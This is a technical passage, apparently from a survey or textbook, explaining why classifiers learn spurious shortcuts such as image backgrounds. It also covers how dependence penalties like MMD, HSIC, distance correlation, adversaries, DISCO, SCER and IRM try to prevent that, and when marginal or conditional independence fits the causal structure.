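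The shortcut gets weight here because the hardest waterbird on land has a core score above 1. If that score were exactly 1, the second condition would be w_c − 2w_s ≥ 1, and adding it to the first would give w_c ≥ 1. The best weights would then be (1, 0), with no weight on the shortcut. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use this case to show that a spurious correlation alone is not enough to mislead a maximum-margin classifier.

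Real data tend to leave the extra room because counterexamples are rare. The hardest of 90 birds is likely to be harder than the hardest of 10. Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed on images of digits and objects that separating more examples takes a longer weight vector. Let r be the length needed to separate the counterexamples using core features, divided by the length needed for all the examples. For a background score of ±1, and under conditions that make the task easy, they prove that

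1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1

When r is close to 1, the shortcut's weight must be close to 0. As counterexamples become rarer, r approaches 0 and the weight rises to about 1. At that weight, reversing the background changes the score by about 2, which is enough to overturn a margin of 1.

Even when the maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, training may stop long before reaching that classifier. At the start, every example has about the same influence on the update. If the background agrees with the label in 90% of examples, its weight initially grows in proportion to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Later updates remove this weight very slowly, because the loss has become small. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core feature's shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. At that rate, the ratio left after 1,000 steps takes about a million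 steps to halve. They also took a balanced dataset and duplicated the images in which the shortcut agrees with the label until these outnumbered the counterexamples ten to one. This left the maximum-margin solution unchanged, but neural networks trained on the enlarged set depended more on the shortcut.

Puli and colleagues show that the margin problem can arise in a small model too. Their linear classifier had 300 inputs and 1,000 training examples. One input, the core feature, determined the label, another was a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. The shortcut's values were ten times as large as the core feature's, so a small weight on it had a large effect. The classifier fitted all the training data, using the noise to fit the examples where the shortcut was wrong. On data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time, the classifier's accuracy stayed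 below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

If wide margins are the cause, discouraging large scores should help. Puli and colleagues tested several losses designed to do this. One, which adds λf(X)² to the cross-entropy, raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds, from 72.8% to 81.4% on CelebA and from 60.1% to 69.9% on CivilComments. The team chose the settings for these results using group labels in the validation data, but the gains persisted without such labels. The experiments support the margin explanation but do not rule out other reasons the extra term helps.

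Puli and colleagues also found that changing the learning rate (the size of each update) and weight penalty could change standard training's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points. They suggest that large values make training too unstable to maximise the margin. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also reports a benefit from large learning rates when the core feature fully predicts the label.

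### Large models can memorise the exceptions

A model with enough parameters can also memorise an example, fitting it by details found only in that example, such as the noise in one photograph. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue that training favours solutions that memorise few examples. To fit the earlier set of 100 photographs perfectly, the background classifier would have to memorise the 10 it gets wrong, and the bird classifier would have to memorise 20.

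Their proof makes the same comparison in a linear model with many noise inputs, measuring each solution by the squared length of its weight vector. This squared length grows with the number of counterexamples if the model uses the shortcut, and with the total number of examples if it uses a noisy core feature. The shortcut therefore needs a shorter weight vector when counterexamples are rare enough. This argument assumes that the core feature is noisier than the shortcut, so it does not explain cases where the core feature is perfectly clear. The theorem also assumes an extreme imbalance, with at most one counterexample in 2,001 examples.

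With reweighting, the smallest network on CelebA had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, while networks large enough to fit every training example scored below 40%. On Waterbirds, the best small model reached 73.4% and the best model that fitted all the data reached 57.6%. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets. With standard training, worst-group accuracy was below 50% on CelebA and about 56% on Waterbirds at every size. Increasing a network's size can therefore make reweighting ineffective, but these experiments do not show that it makes standard training much worse.

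The margin argument explains why reweighting fails here. Counting a waterbird on land 20 times does not change its position, so the maximum-margin boundary stays where it was. Discarding majority examples can move the boundary because some of the discarded examples are the hard ones nearest to it. When Sagawa and colleagues discarded examples until all groups were the same size, larger models had better worst-group accuracy.

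Later work found that size can also help pretrained networks. When LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned such networks on the four standard benchmarks in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, but only with suitable class balancing. A small model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding the shortcut.

### What ordinary weight penalties do

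Developers often add λ‖w‖² to the loss to keep weights small, which is called ridge regularisation or weight decay. This penalty does not refer to the spurious attribute, and it can increase dependence on it. Consider a core feature and a spurious feature, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The target equals the core feature, and there is unlimited data. Minimising the average squared error plus the penalty gives these weights:

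| Penalty strength λ | Core weight | Spurious weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The penalty squares each weight, so splitting the weight between two correlated features gives a smaller penalty than putting it all on one. A very strong penalty shrinks both weights, but then the model has little predictive power.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove that the same pattern holds with many features and limited data. They measure dependence by keeping an image's background, replacing its main object with an unrelated one, and checking how strongly the model's output still varies with the original label. For linear regression with more examples than inputs, this dependence is zero on average without a penalty. It rises as the penalty grows from zero and vanishes when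 the penalty becomes very large. If there is enough data and the core features are uncorrelated with one another, the penalty with the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in the range where dependence is still rising, so choosing the penalty by average performance selects a model that uses the shortcut.

They also define simplicity statistically. A spurious feature is simple if most of its variation lies along a few directions, as when all the pixels of a blue background change together. Their upper bound on how much a model depends on the feature increases with the variance along the direction in which the feature varies most. In photographs of boats and trucks, dependence fell when they transformed the backgrounds to spread the variation more evenly across directions.

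Their result on model size concerns random-feature models, which apply fixed random weights and a nonlinear function to the input and train only the final layer. When such a model has many more parameters p than examples n, it behaves like linear regression with the penalty

λ̃ = 2dμ̃²/(nμ₁²) + 2dλ/(pμ₁²)

Here 2d is the number of inputs, and μ₁ and μ̃ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the function. The first term remains even when λ = 0, so the model can depend on the spurious feature without any explicit penalty. This term does not contain p, so making a very wide model wider does not remove the effect.

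Sagawa and colleagues found that a strong weight penalty improved the worst-group accuracy of large models, but only with reweighting and not under standard training, so their result need not conflict with this analysis. With reweighting, the penalty stops the model from memorising the counterexamples, and the weighted loss makes errors on them count more. Group DRO, a method that trains on the worst group's loss, needs strong regularisation for the same reason.

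### What a remedy has to change

More data with the same bias does not remove these incentives. With 10,000 photographs in the same proportions as the original 100, the background classifier would misclassify 1,000 and the bird classifier 2,000, so the shortcut would still require less memorisation. Extra data can help a model that can represent the core feature exactly, as in Bombari and Mondelli's unpenalised regression, but developers cannot count on this for a neural network.

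A remedy can instead change the weight or number of examples in each group. Changing the weights alone may achieve little if the model can fit every example, so developers need to limit how closely it fits the training data or discard some examples from the majority group. They can also retrain only the final layer on balanced data. This can work if the network's representation already contains the core feature, as it did in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with a larger share of counterexamples. It cannot work if the shortcut prevented the network from learning that feature.

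The remaining option is to change the objective to penalize use of the shortcut. In the worked example, moving a waterbird from water to land lowers its score by 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. If core scores have the same distribution on both backgrounds, the average scores of waterbirds on water and on land also differ by 1.2. A dependence penalty raises the objective when there are such differences, and this increase can outweigh the benefit of the shortcut's wider margin. But the penalty has to remain active on the training data, and some penalties vanish once a model fits every example.

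## How does a dependence penalty work?

A dependence penalty adds a second term to the training loss, so the objective becomes

min_θ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ · D(U, A)

The sum is the prediction loss from standard training. D measures the statistical dependence between U and the attribute A, where U is either the prediction Ŷ or the representation φ(X). D is zero when U and A are independent and positive otherwise. Developers who want conditional independence use D(U, A | Y) instead. Developers also set λ, which determines how much extra prediction loss is worth accepting for a given reduction in dependence.

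A constant predictor makes the penalty zero, as Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2026) note in *DISCO*. The penalty by itself therefore does not favour good features, and a very large λ can drive training towards a nearly constant model.

### One training step

Suppose a training batch holds two photographs of birds against land (A = 0) and two against water (A = 1). The network gives the land photographs probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 of showing a waterbird, and the water photographs 0.6 and 0.8. The average outputs are 0.3 for land and 0.7 for water. The simplest penalty is the squared difference between these averages, (0.7 − 0.3)² = 0.16.

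The training program then differentiates this penalty with respect to each output. The derivative is 2 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.4 for each water picture and −0.4 for each land picture. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so the penalty pushes both water outputs down and both land outputs up, whichever bird the picture shows. The prediction loss pushes each output towards its own label. The program multiplies the penalty's gradient by λ, adds the prediction loss's gradient, and backpropagates the sum through the layers to update the parameters. Reducing the weight on a feature such as blue pixels moves all four outputs in the direction that lowers the penalty, and accuracy falls little if the model can classify the birds by shape instead.

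The attribute enters this calculation only through the penalty. Training therefore requires a record of each image's background, but prediction does not, because the function f_θ takes only the image as input. Makar and colleagues call such records auxiliary labels and note that they often exist as metadata during training but not afterwards.

The choice of U determines whether the penalty stays active once the model fits the training data. If a network gives every training waterbird a probability near 1 and every landbird a probability near 0, the probabilities hardly differ between backgrounds among birds of one kind, so a conditional penalty on them is close to zero. The scores the network uses to compute those probabilities can still differ. In the earlier margin example, a waterbird on water scored 1.2 higher than an equally recognisable one on land, although the classifier labelled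 every training bird correctly. A penalty on the scores or on the representation would still be positive there.

Makar and colleagues penalise the representation, whereas Kavak and colleagues penalise only the final prediction, so the internal layers can still represent the attribute if that helps them extract the core feature.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Two groups can have the same average output and still have different distributions. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such differences through a kernel, a function k(u, v) that gives the similarity of two values. Let U₀ and U₀′ be independent draws from the group with A = 0, and U₁ and U₁′ independent draws from the group with A = 1. Then

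MMD² = E k(U₀, U₀′) + E k(U₁, U₁′) − 2 E k(U₀, U₁)

This is the sum of the average similarities within each group, minus twice the average similarity between the groups. Averages over pairs of examples in a batch replace the expectations.

The linear kernel is k(u, v) = uv. For the four outputs above, the average product is 0.09 within the land group, 0.49 within the water group and 0.21 between the two groups. Squared MMD is therefore 0.09 + 0.49 − 2 × 0.21 = 0.16, which is again the squared difference in means.

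Now suppose both land outputs are 0.5 and the water outputs are 0.1 and 0.9. Both groups average 0.5, so the linear kernel gives 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.50 = 0. Yet the backgrounds clearly affect the outputs, since the network is confident only on water. The Gaussian kernel is

k(u, v) = exp(−(u − v)² / 2σ²)

With the bandwidth σ set to 0.4, the average similarity is 1 within the land group, 0.568 within the water group and 0.607 between them, so the squared MMD is about 0.35.

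The bandwidth σ sets the scale on which two outputs count as similar. With σ = 4, every similarity in this example is close to 1, and squared MMD falls to 0.00007. With σ = 0.04, squared MMD rises to 1.5, but the outputs of different groups are so dissimilar that moving one slightly barely changes squared MMD, so the gradient is close to zero. A useful bandwidth is comparable in size to the differences between outputs.

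*Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues, 2012) gives another way to read MMD, as the largest difference between the groups' averages that any function in a certain class can produce. The kernel determines the class. The linear kernel allows only linear functions, so it compares only means. A kernel is characteristic if its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, unlike the linear kernel.

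Computing MMD takes time proportional to the square of the number of examples, because it compares every pair. *B-tests* (2013) describes a faster estimate that uses each example only once but has higher variance, and a compromise that computes the full comparison within blocks and averages the results. A batch of 256 examples has only 65,536 ordered pairs, so the full comparison usually takes little time compared with running the network.

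Averages over all pairs include each example's similarity to itself, which makes the estimate too high on average. Leaving out these self-pairs removes the bias. In the first example, this changes the linear-kernel result from 0.16 to 0.08 + 0.48 − 0.42 = 0.14.

Makar and colleagues combine MMD on the representation with reweighting. Each example gets the weight

u(y, a) = P(Y = y) P(A = a) / P(Y = y, A = a)

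In the collection of 100 photographs, a waterbird on water gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.45 ≈ 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.05 = 5. Each combination of bird type and background then counts as 25 photographs, so label and attribute are unrelated in the weighted data. Both the prediction loss and the averages in the MMD formula use these weights.

To choose λ and the bandwidth, Makar and colleagues first discard every model whose MMD on held-out data differs significantly from zero, then take the most accurate of the rest. They measure MMD on held-out data because a network can reduce it on the training examples without reducing it in the population.

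### HSIC and attributes of any type

MMD compares two groups, so it does not apply directly to an attribute such as age. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) instead compares two joint distributions: the actual distribution of U and A together, and the one they would have if each kept its own distribution but they were independent. *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (2026) defines HSIC as the MMD between these two. It uses one kernel k for U and another kernel l for A, and multiplies them. For a batch of n examples, with kᵢⱼ = k(uᵢ, uⱼ) and lᵢⱼ = l(aᵢ, aⱼ),

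HSIC = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ kᵢⱼ lᵢⱼ + (1/n⁴) (Σᵢⱼ kᵢⱼ)(Σᵢⱼ lᵢⱼ) − (2/n³) Σᵢⱼₘ kᵢⱼ lᵢₘ

HSIC is large when pairs of examples with similar attributes also tend to have similar outputs. If both kernels are characteristic, HSIC is zero only when the outputs and attributes are independent. The amount of computation is again proportional to n², because the triple sum can be computed from just the row totals of the two similarity tables.

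With a yes-or-no attribute, HSIC reduces to a rescaled MMD. Code the attribute as 0 or 1, let p be the share of examples with A = 1, and use the linear kernel l(a, a′) = aa′. A kernel is an inner product of feature vectors, so let ψ(U) be the feature vector behind k, with mean μ₁ when A = 1 and μ₀ when A = 0. Squared MMD is ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖². HSIC is the squared length of the covariance between ψ(U) and A, which is

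E[ψ(U) A] − E[ψ(U)] E[A]
= pμ₁ − p(pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀)
= p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Squaring the length gives

HSIC = p²(1 − p)² · MMD²

*Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2018) derives a relation of this form by rearranging the sums. If the kernel on A equals 1 for matching values and 0 otherwise, the factor doubles. With more than two categories, HSIC with that kernel is a weighted sum of squared MMDs, each comparing one category with the whole population.

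The factor shrinks HSIC when an attribute is rare. In the batch of four, p = 0.5 and HSIC is 0.16 / 16 = 0.01. If only 10% of examples had water backgrounds, the same difference between the groups would give an HSIC of about 0.0013, nearly eight times smaller. A λ that works for a balanced attribute can therefore be far too small for a rare one.

### Distance correlation

Distance correlation starts from how far apart examples are. For each pair in a batch, let dᵢⱼ be the distance between their outputs and eᵢⱼ the distance between their attributes. From each entry of the two tables, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add back the mean of the whole table. Call the centred entries d̃ᵢⱼ and ẽᵢⱼ. The squared distance covariance and distance correlation are

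dCov²(U, A) = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ d̃ᵢⱼ ẽᵢⱼ

dCor²(U, A) = dCov²(U, A) / √(dCov²(U, U) · dCov²(A, A))

Sejdinovic and colleagues proved that distance covariance is a case of HSIC with kernels built from distances. The ordinary Euclidean distance needs no bandwidth. Dividing distance covariance by the spread of each variable gives distance correlation, which lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying every output by ten leaves distance correlation unchanged but increases squared MMD with a linear kernel a hundredfold. In principle, a network can therefore lower an MMD penalty, but not distance correlation, just by shrinking its scores or representation.

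The table applies the measures to the two batches of four.

| Measure | 0.2, 0.4 against 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 against 0.1, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared MMD, linear kernel | 0.16 | 0 |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel, σ = 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| HSIC, same Gaussian kernel on the outputs, linear on A | 0.042 | 0.022 |
| Squared distance correlation | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The values in a column differ widely although the outputs are the same, so a λ chosen for one measure does not carry over to another.

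### Penalties that train a second network

Kernels and distances are fixed formulas. The alternative is to train a second network alongside the model to detect whatever dependence remains.

Mutual information is the usual target. It measures how far the joint distribution P(U, A) is from the product P(U)P(A), and it is zero only under independence. If the output reveals a balanced yes-or-no attribute perfectly, the mutual information is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Nobody can compute it directly for a high-dimensional representation, but any function T(u, a) gives a lower bound:

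I(U; A) ≥ E_joint[T(U, A)] − ln E_product[exp T(U, A)]

The mutual information neural estimator (MINE) uses a neural network for T. Each round evaluates T on real pairs of outputs and attributes, and on pairs made by shuffling the attributes within the batch. T is adjusted to raise the bound, and the main model is then adjusted to lower it. If T is poorly trained, the bound is far below the true mutual information and the penalty is too weak.

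Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, use MINE and distance correlation differently. They divide the representation into two parts, train one to predict the disease and the other to predict the patient's sex, and penalise dependence between the parts. The second part can then hold the information about sex. MINE takes longer to train than distance correlation, because T needs several updates for each update of the main network.

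An adversary is a classifier that predicts the attribute from the representation. Let ℓ_Y be the loss for predicting the label and ℓ_A the adversary's loss. The adversary's parameters change to reduce ℓ_A, while the main network's change to reduce

ℓ_Y − λ ℓ_A

so the network benefits when the adversary does badly. Gradient reversal carries out both updates in one pass. A special layer sits between the representation and the adversary. It passes the representation forward unchanged, but on the way back it flips the sign of the gradient. The adversary therefore receives the ordinary gradient, and the layers below receive the opposite one. Kavak and colleagues use separate steps instead: they update the network on the label, then the adversary alone, then the network alone with the reversed gradient.

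Adversarial training is closely related to MINE. When the attribute is categorical and the adversary uses cross-entropy loss, the attribute's entropy H(A) minus the adversary's average loss is also a lower bound on the mutual information. For a balanced yes-or-no attribute, H(A) is 0.69 nats, so a loss that stays at 0.69 gives a lower bound of zero. The information may be gone, or the adversary may be too weak to detect it.

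Alternating the updates can also make training cycle without removing any information from the representation. With the adversary fixed, the network can raise ℓ_A by swapping the codes for water and land. The adversary's predictions then become wrong, but the representation contains as much information as before, and the adversary recovers it in its next updates.

### Estimating dependence among examples with the same label

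To estimate conditional dependence when the label has only a few categories, the program can split the batch by label, compute the squared MMD between the attribute groups in each part, and average the results. In the bird example, this compares waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land, and landbirds on water with landbirds on land.

Small groups make the penalty hard to estimate. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show a waterbird on land, so a random batch of 128 contains none about 22% of the time. Such a batch can't be used to compare waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water. Developers can use larger batches or sample rare groups more often.

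Splitting also fails for a continuous label such as blood pressure, because few examples have exactly the same value. Conditional methods for continuous labels instead use examples with similar values. HSCIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt conditional independence criterion, uses kernel regression to estimate the joint distribution of output and attribute at each label value, then measures dependence there as HSIC does. Kavak and colleagues count five settings that a developer must choose: λ, three bandwidths and the strength of the regression's own penalty.

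CIRCE regresses the attribute on the label alone. This regression does not involve the network, so CIRCE does it once, before training. In the collection of 100 photographs, 90% of waterbirds have water behind them. With water coded as 1, the prediction for a waterbird is 0.9, which leaves a residual of 0.1 for each one on water and −0.9 for each one on land. These residuals average zero among waterbirds, so they contain the variation in background that the label does not explain. CIRCE then penalises any relation between the network's output and the residuals at each label value.

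Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, take a shortcut through an identity for mutual information:

I(φ; A | Y) = I(A; {φ, Y}) − I(A; Y)

Training cannot change I(A; Y), which depends only on the data, so lowering I(A; {φ, Y}) lowers the dependence between A and φ given Y by the same amount. Galstyan and colleagues use HSIC in place of I(A; {φ, Y}). This is an approximation, because the identity does not hold for HSIC. The penalty also cannot reach zero while label and attribute are associated in the data.

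Kavak and colleagues' method, DISCO, is a conditional form of distance correlation. For each example i, it gives every example j a weight wᵢⱼ that is large when the labels of i and j are close, with the weights for each i summing to 1. It then uses these weights to compute a distance covariance around i. The direct calculation centres the two tables of distances separately for every i, so a batch of n examples needs n tables of n² entries. With 1,000 examples, that is a billion numbers, or about 4 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

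The variant sDISCO avoids storing these tables. Multiplying out the centred products gives, for each i,

Vᵢ = Σⱼₘ wᵢⱼ wᵢₘ dⱼₘ eⱼₘ + (Σⱼₘ wᵢⱼ wᵢₘ dⱼₘ)(Σⱼₘ wᵢⱼ wᵢₘ eⱼₘ) − 2 Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (Σₘ wᵢₘ dⱼₘ)(Σₘ wᵢₘ eⱼₘ)

A program can compute all three terms, for every i at once, from products of n-by-n matrices. For instance, multiplying the matrix of weights by the matrix of distances gives the sums over m in the last term. Memory falls from order n³ to order n², or about 4 megabytes per matrix with 1,000 examples. The number of arithmetic operations is still of order n³, but graphics processors multiply matrices quickly. The method then divides each Vᵢ by the matching measure of spread, as in ordinary distance correlation, and averages the results over i. A simpler variant, DISCOₘ, calculates Vᵢ for only a random fifth of the batch.

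Kavak and colleagues compare what each conditional penalty can handle:

| Penalty | Continuous attribute | Continuous label | Several attributes at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD within each label | No | No | Limited |
| Adversary | Yes | Yes | Limited |
| HSCIC, CIRCE, DISCO | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Splitting by several attributes multiplies the number of groups and leaves fewer examples in each. An adversary needs a separate output for each attribute, and these outputs can miss attributes that matter only in combination. Kernel and distance methods treat age, sex and scanner as one vector. The units then matter, since a 40-year age gap would outweigh any difference in a 0/1 variable unless the developer rescales the variables.

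### SCER: comparing group averages

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, penalise a simpler quantity, the difference between groups' average representations. Their method, SCER, averages the representation within each group of label y and attribute a to get μ(y, a). From these averages it computes two directions:

- The spurious direction Δ_spur is the average of |μ(y, a) − μ(y, a′)| over labels. It compares waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land.
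- The core direction Δ_core is the average of |μ(y, a) − μ(y′, a)| over attribute values. It compares waterbirds with landbirds on the same background.

Let βⱼ be the final layer's weights for class j, m the number of classes and Σ the covariance matrix of the representations. Park and colleagues define each loss as the alignment between the weights and a direction, multiplied by the direction's size. The size cancels, which leaves

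L_spur = (1/m) Σⱼ (βⱼ · Δ_spur) / √(βⱼᵀ Σ βⱼ)

and the same expression with Δ_core for L_core. The denominator is the standard deviation of class j's score, so L_spur is roughly the gap in scores between backgrounds, in standard deviations. SCER adds λ_spur L_spur − λ_core L_core to the worst-group loss of group DRO. It therefore rewards separation between the labels as well as penalising separation between the backgrounds.

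A theorem motivates this combination. Suppose there are two labels and two backgrounds, each group's representations follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, and almost all the training data come from the two majority groups. Let S be the gap in score that comes from the background and C the gap that comes from the bird, both in standard deviations. In the usual case where the minority groups do worst, the worst-group error is F((S − C)/2), where F is the standard normal distribution function. With C = 4, the error is 2.3% when S = 0 and 15.9% when S = 2.

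SCER shares the linear kernel's weakness of comparing only averages, so it gives no penalty when groups' representations have the same mean but different spreads. L_spur can also be negative, so minimising it alone could reverse the dependence. The group DRO loss works against this, because a reversed dependence raises the error of some other group. The theorem uses signed differences between group means, while the algorithm takes absolute values coordinate by coordinate, so the theorem supports the general idea better than the exact formula.

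### Penalties on losses and gradients

Another family of penalties compares the model's loss, or the gradient of its loss, across parts of the training data. It comes from research on data collected in several environments, such as different hospitals, where the strength of the spurious correlation varies from one environment to another.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced along with Colored MNIST, looks for a representation for which the same final layer is optimal in every environment. Their practical version multiplies the model's score f by a dummy number w and minimises

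Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ (dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The derivative is zero if slightly scaling the scores up or down would not reduce the loss there.

In Colored MNIST, the environments are the two halves of the training data, where colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time. A classifier that uses only colour gives one colour the score s and the other −s. The best s is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first environment and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second. The best s for the pooled data is 1.73, which gives derivatives of 0.087 and −0.087. Their squares sum to a penalty of 0.015. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, so a classifier that uses only shape has the same best s in both, ln 3 = 1.10, and its penalty is zero. However, the colour classifier has the lower total loss, at 0.85 against 1.12. The shape classifier has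 the lower objective only if λ exceeds about 19, which helps explain why developers try very large values of λ for IRM.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) introduced V-REx, which penalises the variance of the losses Rₑ across environments. The colour classifier's losses are 0.51 and 0.34, with a variance of 0.0075, while the shape classifier's loss is 0.56 in both. V-REx can also penalise differences in loss unrelated to a shortcut. For example, if one hospital's scanner produces blurrier images, even a model that uses only the disease will have a higher loss there.

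Fishr, by Rame and colleagues, computes a gradient for each training example, which describes how the loss would change with each weight in the final layer. It then penalises differences between environments in the variance of these gradients.

These methods do not require the predictions to have the same distribution in every environment. A perfect bird classifier has almost no loss on either background, so V-REx does not penalise it, whereas a marginal dependence penalty does. But the correlation must differ between the environments. If a developer treats water and land as the two environments in the 100 photographs, a classifier that uses only the background is right 90% of the time in both. Its losses are equal, and neither V-REx nor IRM penalises it.

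Kavak and colleagues avoid this by treating each combination of label and attribute as an environment when they test IRM and Fishr. This grouping requires a categorical attribute, and it changes what IRM's penalty means. Every example in an environment now has the same label, so a larger score for that label always reduces the loss, and no finite score is optimal.

The main theoretical objection to IRM is that it needs many environments. If a second spurious feature, such as the thickness of the pen stroke, agreed with the label 85% of the time in both halves of Colored MNIST, IRM would treat it as stable. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found that in a linear model the number of environments must exceed the number of spurious dimensions. Otherwise, a predictor that uses spurious features can satisfy IRM's condition and have a lower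 loss than the one that uses only core features. For nonlinear models, they constructed predictors that come very close to satisfying the condition in training but fail on data sufficiently unlike the training data.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, argue that IRM's practical penalty is weaker than its principle, because it requires only a zero derivative with respect to a single multiplier, not that the best possible final layer be the same in every environment. They give simple examples in which the practical version selects a predictor that does worse in new environments than one from standard training. The penalty also becomes small when a large network fits every training example with a high score, because the loss and its derivative are then both close to zero. In a small experiment with coloured digits, Galstyan and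 colleagues found that IRM did no better than standard training.

Defenders of IRM can reply that the original guarantee already assumed sufficiently diverse environments, so needing many of them limits where the method applies but does not refute it. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) agree that invariance alone can fail in linear classification when the core features fully determine the label. They modify the method to also limit how much information the representation keeps, and prove that this can restore the guarantee under certain conditions. Even with this change, developers still need environments in which the spurious correlation varies. A dependence penalty can work with data from a single source if someone has recorded the attribute and every combination of label and attribute occurs.

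## Which kind of independence should be enforced?

A developer who adds a dependence penalty must choose between marginal and conditional independence. The wrong choice can make the model depend on the attribute in the opposite direction. In theory, conditional independence is the better choice for anti-causal problems such as the bird photographs. Marginal independence suits some causal problems, and can also work for anti-causal ones if the developer first reweights the data so that label and attribute are unrelated.

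### What marginal independence costs

In the set of 100 photographs, waterbirds make up 90% of the birds on water and 10% of those on land. By the earlier calculation, any classifier that satisfies marginal independence must get at least 40% of the images wrong, however easy the birds are to recognise.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the general result. Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of positive labels for two attribute values, and e₀ and e₁ a classifier's error rates on them. If the classifier satisfies marginal independence, then

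e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

For each attribute value, the share of positive predictions can differ from the share of positive labels by at most the error rate for that value, e₀ or e₁. If both groups have the same share of positive predictions, their shares of positive labels can therefore differ by at most e₀ + e₁. This proof uses no property of the model or the training method, so more data or a better network cannot reduce e₀ + e₁ below that difference.

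The same argument applies when a penalty enforces the condition only partly. If the shares of positive predictions in the two groups differ by g, the groups' error rates must sum to at least |p₀ − p₁| − g. Allowing a gap of 20 percentage points in the bird example lowers the minimum error rate from 40% to 30%.

Average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose 95% of the photographs had water backgrounds, with the same mix of birds on each background as before. A classifier could then label every bird on water correctly but call 90% of the birds on land waterbirds. Its error rate would be 80% on land but only 4% overall.

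Marginal independence can also reverse the dependence it should remove. Suppose we start from the perfect classifier and change just enough answers to get 25 "waterbird" labels on each background:

| Labelled "waterbird" | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 25 of 45 (56%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Landbirds | 0 of 5 (0%) | 20 of 45 (44%) |

For either kind of bird, the classifier is now more likely to answer "waterbird" when the background is land. Its accuracy is 60% with the original group proportions, 78% with equal groups and 96% with the proportions reversed. Every classifier that reaches the 60% accuracy limit has this reversed dependence for at least one kind of bird.

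Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, observed such a reversal in chest X-rays. They sampled CheXpert so that women made up 90% of the training patients with pneumonia and 10% of the healthy ones. A network trained in the standard way used sex as a shortcut, while one trained with a marginal penalty on the unweighted data learned the opposite dependence.

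### Matching the condition to the causal structure

A counterfactually invariant predictor can use only X_A^⊥, the part of the input that the attribute does not affect. The right independence condition therefore depends on how that part relates statistically to the attribute. Veitch and colleagues derive this relation for three cases.

In an anti-causal task, the label causes X_A^⊥. For example, a bird's shape and its background are associated only because both are associated with the kind of bird. Among waterbirds, shape gives no information about the background, so an invariant predictor satisfies conditional independence. Shape and background are associated across all birds, however, so a useful invariant predictor generally violates marginal independence. Both results hold whether the association between label and attribute comes from a common cause or from selection.

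In a causal task, the input influences the label. Suppose a model predicts whether readers will mark a review as helpful, and the attribute is the review's tone. Book reviews are all upbeat, other reviews are all negative, and half of each kind are detailed. Readers mark a review as helpful if it is detailed or about a book, so product type is a common cause of tone and helpfulness. A model that predicts "helpful" only for detailed reviews ignores tone. It predicts "helpful" for half of the upbeat reviews and half of the negative ones, so its predictions satisfy marginal independence.

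But this predictor violates conditional independence. Readers marked negative reviews as helpful only if they were detailed, so all the negative reviews marked helpful are detailed, compared with only half of the upbeat ones marked helpful. A conditional penalty would therefore push the model away from this predictor, even though it already ignores the attribute.

The remaining case is a causal task in which selection creates the association. Suppose a website tends to archive reviews that are either helpful or upbeat. In the archive, X_A^⊥ is associated with tone only through helpfulness, so the invariant predictor satisfies conditional independence. This result also requires the association to be purely spurious. If an upbeat tone led to longer reviews, and length made reviews more helpful, tone would itself be a cause of the label. Among reviews with the same label, tone would then be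 associated with the label's other causes, as in the book example.

| Task | Source of the association | Condition on an invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Common cause, selection or both | Conditional independence |
| Causal | Common cause only | Marginal independence |
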